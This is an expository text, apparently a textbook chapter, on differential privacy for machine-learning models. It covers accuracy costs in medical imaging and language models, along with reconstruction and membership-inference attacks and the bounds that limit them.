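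## Differential privacy with plenty of data

The lower bounds in the last section are most restrictive for patterns that appear in only a few records. When thousands of records show the same pattern, the noise needed to hide one person can be much smaller than the errors already in the data.

### Noise on a single average

Suppose a hospital asks n patients whether they smoke and wants to publish the share who say yes. Changing one patient's answer moves this share by at most 1/n. To protect the answers, the hospital adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, with scale 1/(nε):

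$$\tilde p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i+\text{Lap}\!\left(\frac{1}{n\varepsilon}\right).$$

Shifting the centre of this distribution by 1/n changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. The published share therefore satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, and this guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other patient's answer.

The published share would contain some error without the noise, because the hospital asked only n people. If half the population smokes, this sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The privacy noise has a standard deviation of √2/(nε). The two are independent, so the standard deviation of the total error is

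$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4n}+\frac{2}{n^2\varepsilon^2}}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{1+\frac{8}{n\varepsilon^2}}.$$

| Patients | ε | Sampling error | Privacy noise | Increase in total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.00014 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0014 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 200% |

In the first row, the privacy noise still adds error, but too little to notice. In the last row, the noise is almost three times the sampling error and makes the survey close to useless. The noise shrinks as 1/n and the sampling error only as 1/√n, so with enough patients the noise becomes negligible at any fixed ε.

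*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) recommends treating the noise as one more well-understood source of uncertainty. It distinguishes a privacy-first strategy, which fixes the protection and accepts the resulting accuracy, from a utility-first strategy, which fixes the accuracy and accepts the resulting protection. If the hospital wants to limit the increase in its total error from privacy to 1%, it needs an ε of at least about 20/√n for n patients, which is 2 for 100 patients, 0.2 for 10,000 and 0.02 for a million.

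All this assumes that patients trust the hospital to collect their true answers and add the noise itself. Under local differential privacy, each person randomises their own answer before sending it. Nam, Park and Lee (2026) note in *Optimal Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in LDP* that this always loses information. At ε = 1, a patient could give the true answer with 73% probability and the opposite answer otherwise. After correcting for the false answers, the hospital's error would be 2.2 times the ordinary sampling error, however many patients it asked.

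### From averages to models

A model has many parameters, and each can reveal something. The last section described a hospital that published the averages of 10,000 features, each +1 or −1, for 100 patients. One patient can move all 10,000 averages, so with Gaussian noise each average needs √10,000 = 100 times as much noise as it would if published alone. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise on each average has a standard deviation of about 8.5, although the averages lie between −1 and 1. The hospital would need roughly 700,000 patients for the noise to fall to the level of the sampling error.

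Private training has the same difficulty, because each step of DP-SGD uses a noisy average of gradients with one coordinate per parameter. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, worked out the cost for convex losses, which include those of logistic regression and least squares. They measured the excess loss, meaning how much worse the trained model does on the whole population than the best possible choice of parameters. For n records and d parameters, the best rate that any differentially private algorithm can guarantee, up to logarithms, is of the order

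$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}.$$

The first term is the error that comes from learning from a sample, and algorithms without privacy have it too. Privacy adds the second. Known lower bounds show that no private algorithm can avoid either term in the worst case, and Bassily and colleagues gave algorithms that match these bounds. When d is about equal to n and ε is about 1, the best previous bound on the error shrank only as n to the power −1/4, so halving it took 16 times as much data. With the new algorithms it takes four times as much, the same as without privacy.

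Their main algorithm is a version of noisy SGD, and the proof depends on choosing the number of steps well. Classical proofs for ordinary SGD use each record only once, but one pass is not accurate enough when every step adds noise. More passes reduce the loss on the training data but make the model depend more on individual records, which widens the generalisation gap. With T steps of size η and gradients no longer than L, changing one record changes the expected loss on any example by at most L²Tη/n. The batches also have to be large enough to keep the noise small. About min(n, n²ε²/d) steps, with batches of about √(εn) records, satisfy these requirements.

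The privacy term is the smaller of the two when

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}<\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d<\varepsilon^2 n.$$

For the hospital's 4,000 leukaemia patients, this allows up to 4,000 parameters at ε = 1 but only 40 at ε = 0.1. The full theorem also contains a factor of log(1/δ), which lowers these limits to about 240 and 2 when δ = 1/n². A logistic regression that sorts patients into three types from 30 measurements has 93 parameters, which is within the limit at ε = 1 but far above it at ε = 0.1. Even within the limit, the theorem bounds the private model's excess loss only to a constant multiple of the ordinary rate, so privacy may still noticeably reduce accuracy.

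### Why the formula does not settle the matter for neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex, so training can end at different solutions depending on where it starts. Zhang and colleagues point out that theories based on convexity and smoothness do not describe such networks. Networks also tend to have so many parameters that the formula's privacy term is much larger than its sampling term. For a network with a million parameters, 4,000 patients and ε = 1, it would be about 16 times as large. But the formula describes the hardest problem with that many parameters, and a real diagnostic task may be much easier.

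The formula also compares the private model only with the best model of the same form. The hospital could meet the condition d < ε²n by choosing a tiny model, but that model may diagnose badly even without noise.

Privacy noise can sometimes help a network. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, constructed a task in which private gradient descent provably generalises better than ordinary gradient descent. One part of each artificial image contains a fixed pattern whose sign, plus or minus, gives the class, and the other part contains random noise unrelated to the class.

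Shi and colleagues studied a two-layer network whose units respond very weakly to small inputs but at full strength above a threshold. When the images are noisy enough, ordinary training memorises the noise in each one. The units cross the threshold for this noise first, and the training loss falls to almost zero before the network has learned the pattern. Private training adds random noise to the updates, which also pushes some units over the threshold for the pattern, so the network starts to learn it. Shi and colleagues proved that the ordinary network's error on new images stays above 11% once it has memorised the noise, while the private network has an error of at most 1% if training is stopped early.

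The result holds only if the ratio of noise to signal in the images is between n^(1/q) and √n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of images, and q, which is at least 3, describes the shape of the units' response. For 1,000 images and q = 3, the range is 10 to 32. The experiments used 1,000 images, but their settings did not meet all the theorem's conditions.

| Ratio of noise to signal | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, private training |
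|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 13 | 95% | 100% |
| 22 | 75% | 95% |

The paper gives no ε for these runs. By its own privacy formula, 100 steps at the highest noise level would give an ε of about 42 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so the gain in accuracy may have come with a weak guarantee. A developer with no interest in privacy could also add noise to the updates, so the result is evidence against the blanket claim but not the frontier claim. Shi and colleagues say their conditions are not meant to guide practice.

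The experiments by Zhang and colleagues in the last section, where private training did harm, differ from those by Shi and colleagues mainly in the data. The noise in Zhang and colleagues' images contained information about the class. Memorising the noise cannot help in Shi and colleagues' task, because there it contains no such information.

### Measured losses in medicine

Theory therefore cannot predict how much accuracy a particular network will lose. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues, which covers studies published up to March 2025, lists results for many medical tasks with and without differential privacy. The table shows some of these results.

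| Data | Measure | No privacy | Lower ε | Higher ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG and sensor data | Accuracy | 99.3% | 98.7% (ε = 1) | Not reported |
| Graphs derived from medical images | AUC | 98% | 95% (ε = 1) | 97% (ε = 10) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99% | 88% (ε = 0.9) | 95% (ε = 7.5) |
| Electronic health records | AUC | 80% | 66% (ε = 1) | 68% (ε = 10) |
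| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69% | About 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) |
| Tissue slides | Accuracy | 82% | 81% (ε = 2.9) | 78% (ε = 10) |

Across all the results that the review lists as accuracy or AUC, the median loss is about 8 points when ε is 3 or less and about 3 points when ε is between 5 and 10. At the stricter settings, losses range from less than 1 point to 28. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models can keep clinically acceptable performance at an ε of about 10, especially in imaging, but that an ε of about 1 often leads to substantial losses, which are larger for small or varied datasets.

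A loss in percentage points can understate the harm. For brain MRI, the 8.5-point drop at ε = 1 nearly doubled the share of wrong answers, from 9.9% to 18.4%. An ε of 10 is also a weak guarantee on its own.

These figures are uncertain. In the row for tissue slides, accuracy was three points higher with the stronger guarantee. The best achievable accuracy never falls as protection loosens, so the difference must come from tuning or chance. The studies also differ in their datasets, networks and pretraining, and many do not report how they calculated ε. The medians describe what researchers have obtained so far, but a hospital cannot use them to forecast its own loss of accuracy.

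### Private language models

Language models are trained on far more data than any hospital has. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how to use that much data under a privacy guarantee. They trained BERT-style models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of privacy noise. From the results, they estimated the loss for other combinations of model size, compute, ε and number of people, assuming each person contributes one 512-token sequence.

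The loss depends mainly on the noise-batch ratio, the noise left in the average gradient after dividing by the batch size. Dividing by a larger batch lowers this ratio, but larger batches also include any given person more often, so the same ε requires more noise. Eventually the two effects cancel, and larger batches then help only if the dataset or ε also grows.

In private training, more computing stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stopped improving at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, when the best model had 114 million parameters. Ordinary language models keep improving far beyond that. Private models should also be much smaller for the same amount of computing. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best ordinary one. Private models train on far more text relative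 to their size, typically 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter for ε between 1 and 10, compared with about 20 in ordinary training.

These figures show that part of the measured penalty for privacy comes from poor choices of training settings. Developers who copied the settings for ordinary models would train a private model that was much too large. McKenna and colleagues estimate that the right settings can reduce the computing needed by a factor of 5 to 100 for about the same privacy and accuracy. The penalty is still large with those settings. For a model with a billion parameters, they suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations. In comparison, ordinary scaling laws suggest that about two billion examples would be enough for a model with 20 billion parameters.

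Google used an improved version of these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, for a total of about 53,000 tokens per parameter.

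The guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or even a whole document. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Someone whose medical history appeared in seven sequences might have a guarantee of only about ε = 14.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from VaultGemma, Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019.

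| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy accounts for only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also benefited from later changes in Google's training methods. In return, the team detected no memorisation in VaultGemma. When they gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages.

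VaultGemma lost the most on general knowledge, where a model has to remember particular facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, and used another language model to check what share of the claims the real article supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3, and 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model that had trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but had twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although OpenAI trained it before these articles existed. On AI topics, however, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%.

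*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private pretraining, including it among four models to find out whether private pretraining affects what a model later memorises. Google has used larger models for private fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train an existing model on sensitive data. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for private training, reports fine-tuning models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines.

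### Pretraining on public data

Fine-tuning is the most common way to reduce the accuracy lost to privacy protection. A developer first trains a model on public data without protection, then continues with DP-SGD on the private records. The model has already learned general features such as shapes or grammar, so the private records are needed only for the new task. Fine-tuning may also help because the error bound in the convex theorem is proportional to the size of the region that the algorithm has to search, and a pretrained model probably starts close to a good solution.

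*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De and colleagues, 2022) helped to establish the approach. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) describes how much the approach changed results on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Training | ε | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, no privacy | None | At least 86.7% |
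| ImageNet only, private | 8 | 39.4% |
| Pretraining on 4 billion web images, then private training on ImageNet | 1 | 86.8% |

Pretraining seems to close the whole 47-point gap, with a much stronger privacy guarantee, but the comparison favors the private model because the ordinary model in the first row did not have the 4 billion extra images. Another model reached 85.7% on ImageNet without training on it, which leaves the ImageNet data perfectly private. Most of the private model's accuracy may therefore have come from the web images rather than private learning.

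Tramèr and colleagues criticise the practice for two main reasons. The first is that data on the public web can be sensitive. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as private. GPT-2 can complete a real person's phone number because he once included it in documents sent to a government body. The fine-tuned model might still reveal the number, and the company could only reply that its guarantee did not cover the data containing it. GPT-2's training data also included a chat log of several thousand messages whose writers probably did not know it was public.

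Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do harm even with information that is already online, because it can spread that information much further and into new contexts, just as someone can do harm by collecting scattered personal details and posting them in one place. They suggest pretraining on curated sources such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have consented, but much of the benefit of pretraining has come from huge uncurated collections. A developer can also pretrain with differential privacy, as Google did with VaultGemma, but the resulting model is less accurate.

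Large pretrained models create a further privacy problem if they do not fit on a phone or a hospital computer. Users then have to send their data to a cloud service. This objection is weaker than when Tramèr and colleagues first raised it, because small models have improved.

Their second main objection is that the usual tests make pretraining look better than it would be on sensitive data. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and treat CIFAR-10 as the private dataset, although every CIFAR-10 class also appears in ImageNet. Some pretrained on JFT, an image collection that Google has not released, and treated ImageNet as private, although any researcher can download it. Medical images may be very different from anything on the public web. Without further training, one large model trained on web images was 59.6% accurate on a medical benchmark, just above guessing.

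Evidence from chest X-rays is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues cite later work in which models pretrained on general images, then privately fine-tuned on X-rays, came close to the best non-private models. That work did not include private training from scratch, so it does not show how much the pretraining helped. In the comparison by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues described earlier, private training lowered the AUC far more after pretraining on everyday photographs than after pretraining on other patients' X-rays.

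Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private fine-tuning can teach a language model facts that its pretraining did not cover. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training data ended in 2020, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Some were about AI products that did not exist in 2020. Others were new articles on scientific topics that other sources in GPT-J's training data had probably covered. The table shows the share of claims that the real articles supported.

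| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

On science topics, private fine-tuning improved the model about a third as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. On AI topics, it improved the model a fifth as much at ε = 16 and not at all at ε = 8. It did not significantly damage the model's existing knowledge. The private models often had lower perplexity on the science articles than the ordinary one, so a developer who relied on that common measure could have concluded that privacy had not reduced performance.

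Differential privacy is supposed to stop a model from learning a fact that appears in only one record. But it can also stop the model from learning facts that many records contain. Ramesh and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated each fact 1 to 60 times in each pass through the data. Without privacy noise, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε of 13 or less, it learned none.

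The definition of differential privacy does not require this failure, because its protection weakens quickly for information that 60 records share. The invented facts came to only 580 sentences per pass, so the experiment may mainly show how DP-SGD behaves with little data. With millions of records and much larger batches, 60 mentions might be enough to stand out from the noise, or they might still be too few.

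## Protection against one kind of attack only

Differential privacy with a small ε limits everything an attacker can learn about a single record, including whether it was in the training data. Many medical models lose several points of accuracy at such settings. Some researchers therefore propose identifying the attack that would do real harm and adding only enough noise to stop it.

Whether it makes sense to protect only against reconstruction depends on the training data. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, give the example of a model trained on photographs that people shared privately on a social network. Their membership of the network may be public, so the main danger is that someone reconstructs the photographs. A hospital that trained a model on everyone it had ever X-rayed would be in a similar position. But the hospital with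 the leukaemia classifier would also need to hide whose records it used, because being in its training data amounts to a diagnosis.

### Why a whole record is harder to recover

Suppose an attacker sees one noisy DP-SGD update computed from Anna's photograph, and the update has 150,000 coordinates, one for each pixel value. The clipped gradient has length at most C. The noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.02C, 200 times smaller than in the first section's example.

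A membership attacker already has the photograph, so they can compute the photograph's gradient and measure how far the update extends in that direction. The result is about C if the update used the photograph and about zero if it did not. Since the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.02C, the two cases are 50 standard deviations apart and the attacker is practically never wrong.

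An attacker who does not have the photograph does not know which direction to check, and must estimate all 150,000 values separately. The gradient's typical size in each coordinate is at most 0.0026C, about an eighth of the noise. The noise therefore makes Anna's picture unrecognisable, although it does nothing to hide her membership.

Many attackers have partial knowledge of the record they want. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) describes an attacker with a shortlist of n candidates, who needs log₂ n bits of information to find the right one. With two candidates, this is as easy as membership inference. An attacker who wants only the four digits on a number plate in a photograph has 10,000 candidates and so needs about 13 bits, regardless of what else the photograph shows.

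Balle and colleagues turned this into a formal guarantee. Let Z be the unknown record, drawn from a distribution that represents what the attacker already knows, and let D₋ be all the other training records. A training algorithm M is reconstruction robust if, for every attack R and every D₋,

$$\Pr\big[\text{error}(Z,\,R(M(D_-\cup\{Z\})))\le\eta\big]\;\le\;\gamma .$$

The developer chooses η, the error below which a reconstruction counts as a success. Let κ be the best chance of success without seeing the model. If M satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the guarantee holds with

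$$\gamma=\kappa\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 3,000. With ten equally likely candidates, this sets no limit on the attacker's chance of identifying the right record, but with 10,000 the limit is 30%, and with a billion it is 0.0003%. Balle and colleagues also proved that a large ε is enough to prevent reconstruction when the attacker knows almost nothing about a record with many dimensions. They further proved that an algorithm must satisfy differential privacy if it prevents exact reconstruction even when the attacker has narrowed the record down to any two candidates.

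### How much accuracy a weaker goal buys

Hayes and colleagues derived a much tighter limit for DP-SGD and tested it with an attack. Their attacker sees every update, knows all the other training records and has a shortlist of candidates for the target record. At every step, the attacker computes each candidate's gradient and measures how well it lines up with the noisy update. The attacker then adds up the results for each candidate and guesses the one with the highest total. With ten candidates, the attack succeeded almost as often as the limit allowed, so neither the attack nor the limit could be improved much.

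The target was a network pretrained on ImageNet, with its last layer trained privately on CIFAR-10. The accuracies in the table come from the paper. Each limit is the attacker's highest possible chance of picking the right candidate, calculated from the earlier formula for μ with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Test accuracy | 10 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.88% | 16% | 0.03% | 0.0004% |
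| 10 | 89.09% | 76% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 91.27% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| No privacy | 93.91% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Raising ε from 1 to 10 adds 27 points of accuracy. A developer who worries only about attackers with at least 10,000 candidates might accept ε = 10, although a 4.3% chance of success is still 430 times that of a blind guess. Raising ε to 100 adds only two more points and removes the guarantee even against an attacker with a million candidates.

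The same ε can also allow different amounts of reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4 and the number of training steps at 100, again with ten candidates. When each step used 1% of the data, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time, against a limit of about 20%. When each step used 99%, it succeeded 32% of the time, against a limit of 35%. A developer who wants to prevent reconstruction should therefore calculate that risk for the actual training settings instead of relying on ε.

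Measuring whether an attacker can pick the right answer from a shortlist suits a number plate, but a blurred copy of a face can do harm without being an exact match. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) instead derived a lower limit on the attacker's average error, which they compare with the error of someone who has never seen the model and guesses the population's average image. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, a network with ε = 16 was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below the network without privacy. Any attacker's average error would be at least 51% of the uninformed guesser's when measured pixel by pixel, and at least 59% with a measure closer to human perception.

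This limit holds only on average over the population. In Bourne and Allison's tests, an attack reconstructed some images more accurately than the limit, which is consistent with the theorem. A patient with an unusual scan could therefore be much more exposed than a reader would expect from the published figure.

### Medical images with almost no noise

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, took the idea much further by training networks with values of ε up to a trillion. They used three datasets: RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images; HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin photographs; and MSD Liver, a set of scans for training networks to outline the liver and its tumours. They divided the skin photographs into 1,954 showing conditions that needed immediate treatment and 8,061 showing conditions that did not. The researchers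 trained every network from scratch, five times at each setting.

Ziller and colleagues considered three attackers and calculated theoretical limits for two of them. The first, the worst-case attacker, can interfere with training and already has the images, so they only have to match one of them to the model's updates. The second, the relaxed attacker, does not know the target image beforehand, but has a reconstruction method that either works perfectly or fails, and must tell which results are real training images.

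The third attacker, which they call realistic, has no access to the data but controls the central server in federated learning, where hospitals train a shared model by sending updates instead of records. Ziller and colleagues tested this case with a real attack. The server secretly adds a layer at the front of the network that computes Wx + b from an image x, and tells the hospitals to process one image at a time. If L is the loss, the gradient for row i of W is the image multiplied by the gradient for bᵢ, so the server can recover the image by division:

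$$x=\frac{\nabla_{W_i}L}{\partial L/\partial b_i}.$$

Clipping alone would not stop this, because it shrinks both gradients by the same factor. The protection has to come from the noise.

For the first two datasets, the score in the table is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. For the liver scans, it is the Dice score, which measures how well the network's outline overlaps with the correct one. The last column gives the share of images that the real attack reconstructed.

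| Dataset | ε | Score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 64.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.75% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 69.99% | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.83% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 71.83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.60% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.48% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.83% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
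| | 10⁹ | 51.98% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 51.66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver (liver; tumour) | 1 | 42.84%; 0.96% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| | 8 | 74.71%; 3.01% | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| | 20 | 79.06%; 5.55% | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 91.20%; 29.73% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No privacy | 91.58%; 28.38% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Strong privacy made the skin classifier nearly useless and stopped the other network from finding tumours. At ε = 10⁹, both scored about as well as they did without privacy protection, and the attack reconstructed nothing. On RadImageNet, the score was one point lower even at ε = 10¹², which the researchers report as a statistically significant difference. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They also warn readers not to take the results as permission to use an arbitrarily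 large ε, because future attacks might come closer to the theoretical limits.

That warning matters because the zeros in the last column come from tests of only one attack, which reconstructed each image from a single update. For HAM10000 at ε = 10⁹, σ was 0.02 in the attack tests, as in the example of Anna's photograph, where the noise on each pixel was about eight times the signal. An attacker who could average 100 updates from the same photograph would cut the noise to a tenth, slightly below the signal. Knowing what skin photographs generally look like would also help the attacker. At ε = 10¹⁵, the protection failed even against the tested attack, which recovered 39% of the liver images with an error of 10% or less.

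The definition of success may also miss some harm. An image counted as reconstructed only if its structural similarity to one of the attacker's results was above 80%, but a less faithful copy could still show a tattoo or the outline of a face.

The claim that accuracy is unaffected is also less certain than it appears from the averages. On HAM10000, the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points at ε = 10⁹ and 1.4 points without privacy. With five runs per setting, a 95% confidence interval for the effect of privacy runs from a loss of about 2.8 points to a gain of about 3.4. Ziller and colleagues report p = 0.36, but they did not test for non-inferiority against a margin set in advance.

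An ε this large gives no meaningful guarantee against membership inference, and Ziller and colleagues did not test membership attacks. At this ε, DP-SGD is an empirical defence, and in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, how well it protected the membership of canaries depended heavily on the exact amount of noise.

For a hospital with a large dataset, the RadImageNet result at ε = 8 may be more useful than the one at ε = 10¹². At ε = 8, performance fell by about three points, but even the worst-case attacker had at most a 0.04% chance of reconstructing an image.

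### Choosing the noise from the risk

Developers usually choose ε first and then work out what it means for an attacker. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, reverse the order:

1. The developer sets a limit on the attack, such as a true positive rate of at most 20% at a false positive rate of 1%.
2. For a given amount of noise, an algorithm calculates the best true positive rate that any attacker could achieve at that false positive rate.
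3. A search repeats the calculation with different amounts of noise until it finds the smallest one that meets the limit.

The search takes about a minute for 10,000 steps of DP-SGD. In simulations, it cut the noise needed for the same limit by up to half. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy at the same certified risk rose by up to 18.3 percentage points.

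The gain comes entirely from a better proof, which uses the algorithm's whole curve of ε and δ values instead of a single pair. The method still assumes an attacker who knows every other record and sees every update. Developers who already calculate risk from the whole curve would gain nothing by switching.

Some developers limit an attack's advantage, which is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In one simulation, this cut the noise by a factor of up to 3.5. But an algorithm that published the whole training set with 5% probability would have an advantage of only about 5%. Kulynych and colleagues show that, for some algorithms, limiting the advantage to 50% instead of choosing the corresponding ε could raise the attack's true positive rate by about 30 percentage points at a false positive rate of 10%. They therefore recommend limiting the true positive rate at a low false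 positive rate.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, extended the approach to other attacks. Let f(α) be the lowest false negative rate that a membership attacker can achieve at a false positive rate of α. Then, for an attacker who tries to single out a person's record, infer an attribute or reconstruct the record,

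$$\text{chance of success}\;\le\;1-f(\text{chance of success without the model}).$$

A developer can use this formula to limit the increase in an attacker's chance of success. In another test on film reviews, the researchers allowed an increase of at most 15 percentage points, whatever the attacker knew beforehand. An older method of calculating the risk required so much noise that accuracy was 52%, little better than guessing between two classes. The new method needed about 20% less noise, and accuracy was 70%.

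For the state-level results of the 2020 US census, the standard conversion from ε implies that an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points, while the new formula limits the rise to 52. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (2026), in which two of the researchers explain the work for a wider audience, gives another example where the maximum risk falls from 99% to 26%.

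A developer can make the risk look smaller by assuming that attackers know very little. In the CIFAR-10 table, the same model with ε = 10 limits an attacker's success to 4.3% if the shortlist has 10,000 candidates and to 76% if it has ten. Kulynych and colleagues warn about this problem and ask developers to justify the starting point they assume. Developers who cannot justify it can use the limit that holds for every starting point, but this requires more noise.

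### A guarantee against a weaker attacker

A developer can assume a less powerful attacker instead of naming a different attack. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) limits membership inference by an attacker who cannot insert or choose training records and does not know the other people in the dataset. The attacker knows what the population looks like and can see the average gradient at each training step. The person whose membership is in question comes from the same population.

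To this attacker, the other people's gradients are random, so they help to hide Anna's. Ordinary training therefore gives some protection without any added noise. For a batch of n records and a model with d trainable parameters, the formula of Leemann and colleagues gives, for a typical record,

$$\mu_{\text{step}}\approx\sqrt{d/n},$$

where μ has the same role as before and a smaller value means more protection. With 93 parameters and batches of 1,000 patients, μ is about 0.3 for one step. With a million parameters and batches of 40, it is about 158, which is no protection at all.

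In one experiment, the researchers trained only the last 650 parameters of a network on CIFAR-10. For any μ of 0.86 or more over the whole of training, they needed no added noise, so the model kept full accuracy. When μ is 0.86, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a true positive rate of at most about 1.3%. In most settings, the models were considerably more accurate than differentially private ones with the same μ. However, differential privacy is a stronger guarantee because it also covers an attacker who knows or has chosen all the other records.

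The new guarantee also averages over people drawn from the population, so the "name and shame" mechanism, which reveals whether Anna is in the data and nothing about anyone else, would satisfy it almost perfectly. The proof for real training assumes a limit on how unusual any record's gradient can be. When Leemann and colleagues tested their guarantees with an attack, they set this limit to the value expected for a typical record, so the test provides little evidence about patients with very unusual records.

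### Whether membership inference matters

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that developers should worry much less about membership inference in classifiers. It sets five conditions, all of which an attack must meet to pose a real threat, and applies them to 13 well-known attacks. The attacks' designers had tested them in 61 attack-dataset combinations but had not always published the figures needed to check every condition.

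| Condition | Requirement | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack can disclose something sensitive | The training data cover the whole population, only one confidential value fits what the attacker knows, and the attacker's knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered its population |
| The model does not overfit | Training accuracy is at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of 37 combinations |
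| The model is competitive | Test accuracy is within 5% of the best published result | 12 of 50 combinations |
| The attack is reliable | The false positive rate is near zero, and precision is at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 combinations |
| The attack is affordable | It needs less computation than training the target model | 5 of 13 attacks had a low or moderate cost |

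No attack met even the last four conditions together. The review therefore calls the accuracy lost to differential privacy "disproportionate and unwarranted".

The first condition rests on what the review calls a paradox. If the training data cover only part of a population, a person can plausibly deny being in the data, because someone else might fit the same description. If the data cover everyone, membership is already known, so the attack reveals nothing.

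This argument fails for the leukaemia classifier. The hospital's 4,000 patients are only some of the people with leukaemia, so membership is not public knowledge, but finding out that Anna is one of them still reveals her diagnosis. Even according to the review, revealing membership of such a dataset can violate privacy, so some harms do not require the dataset to cover the whole population.

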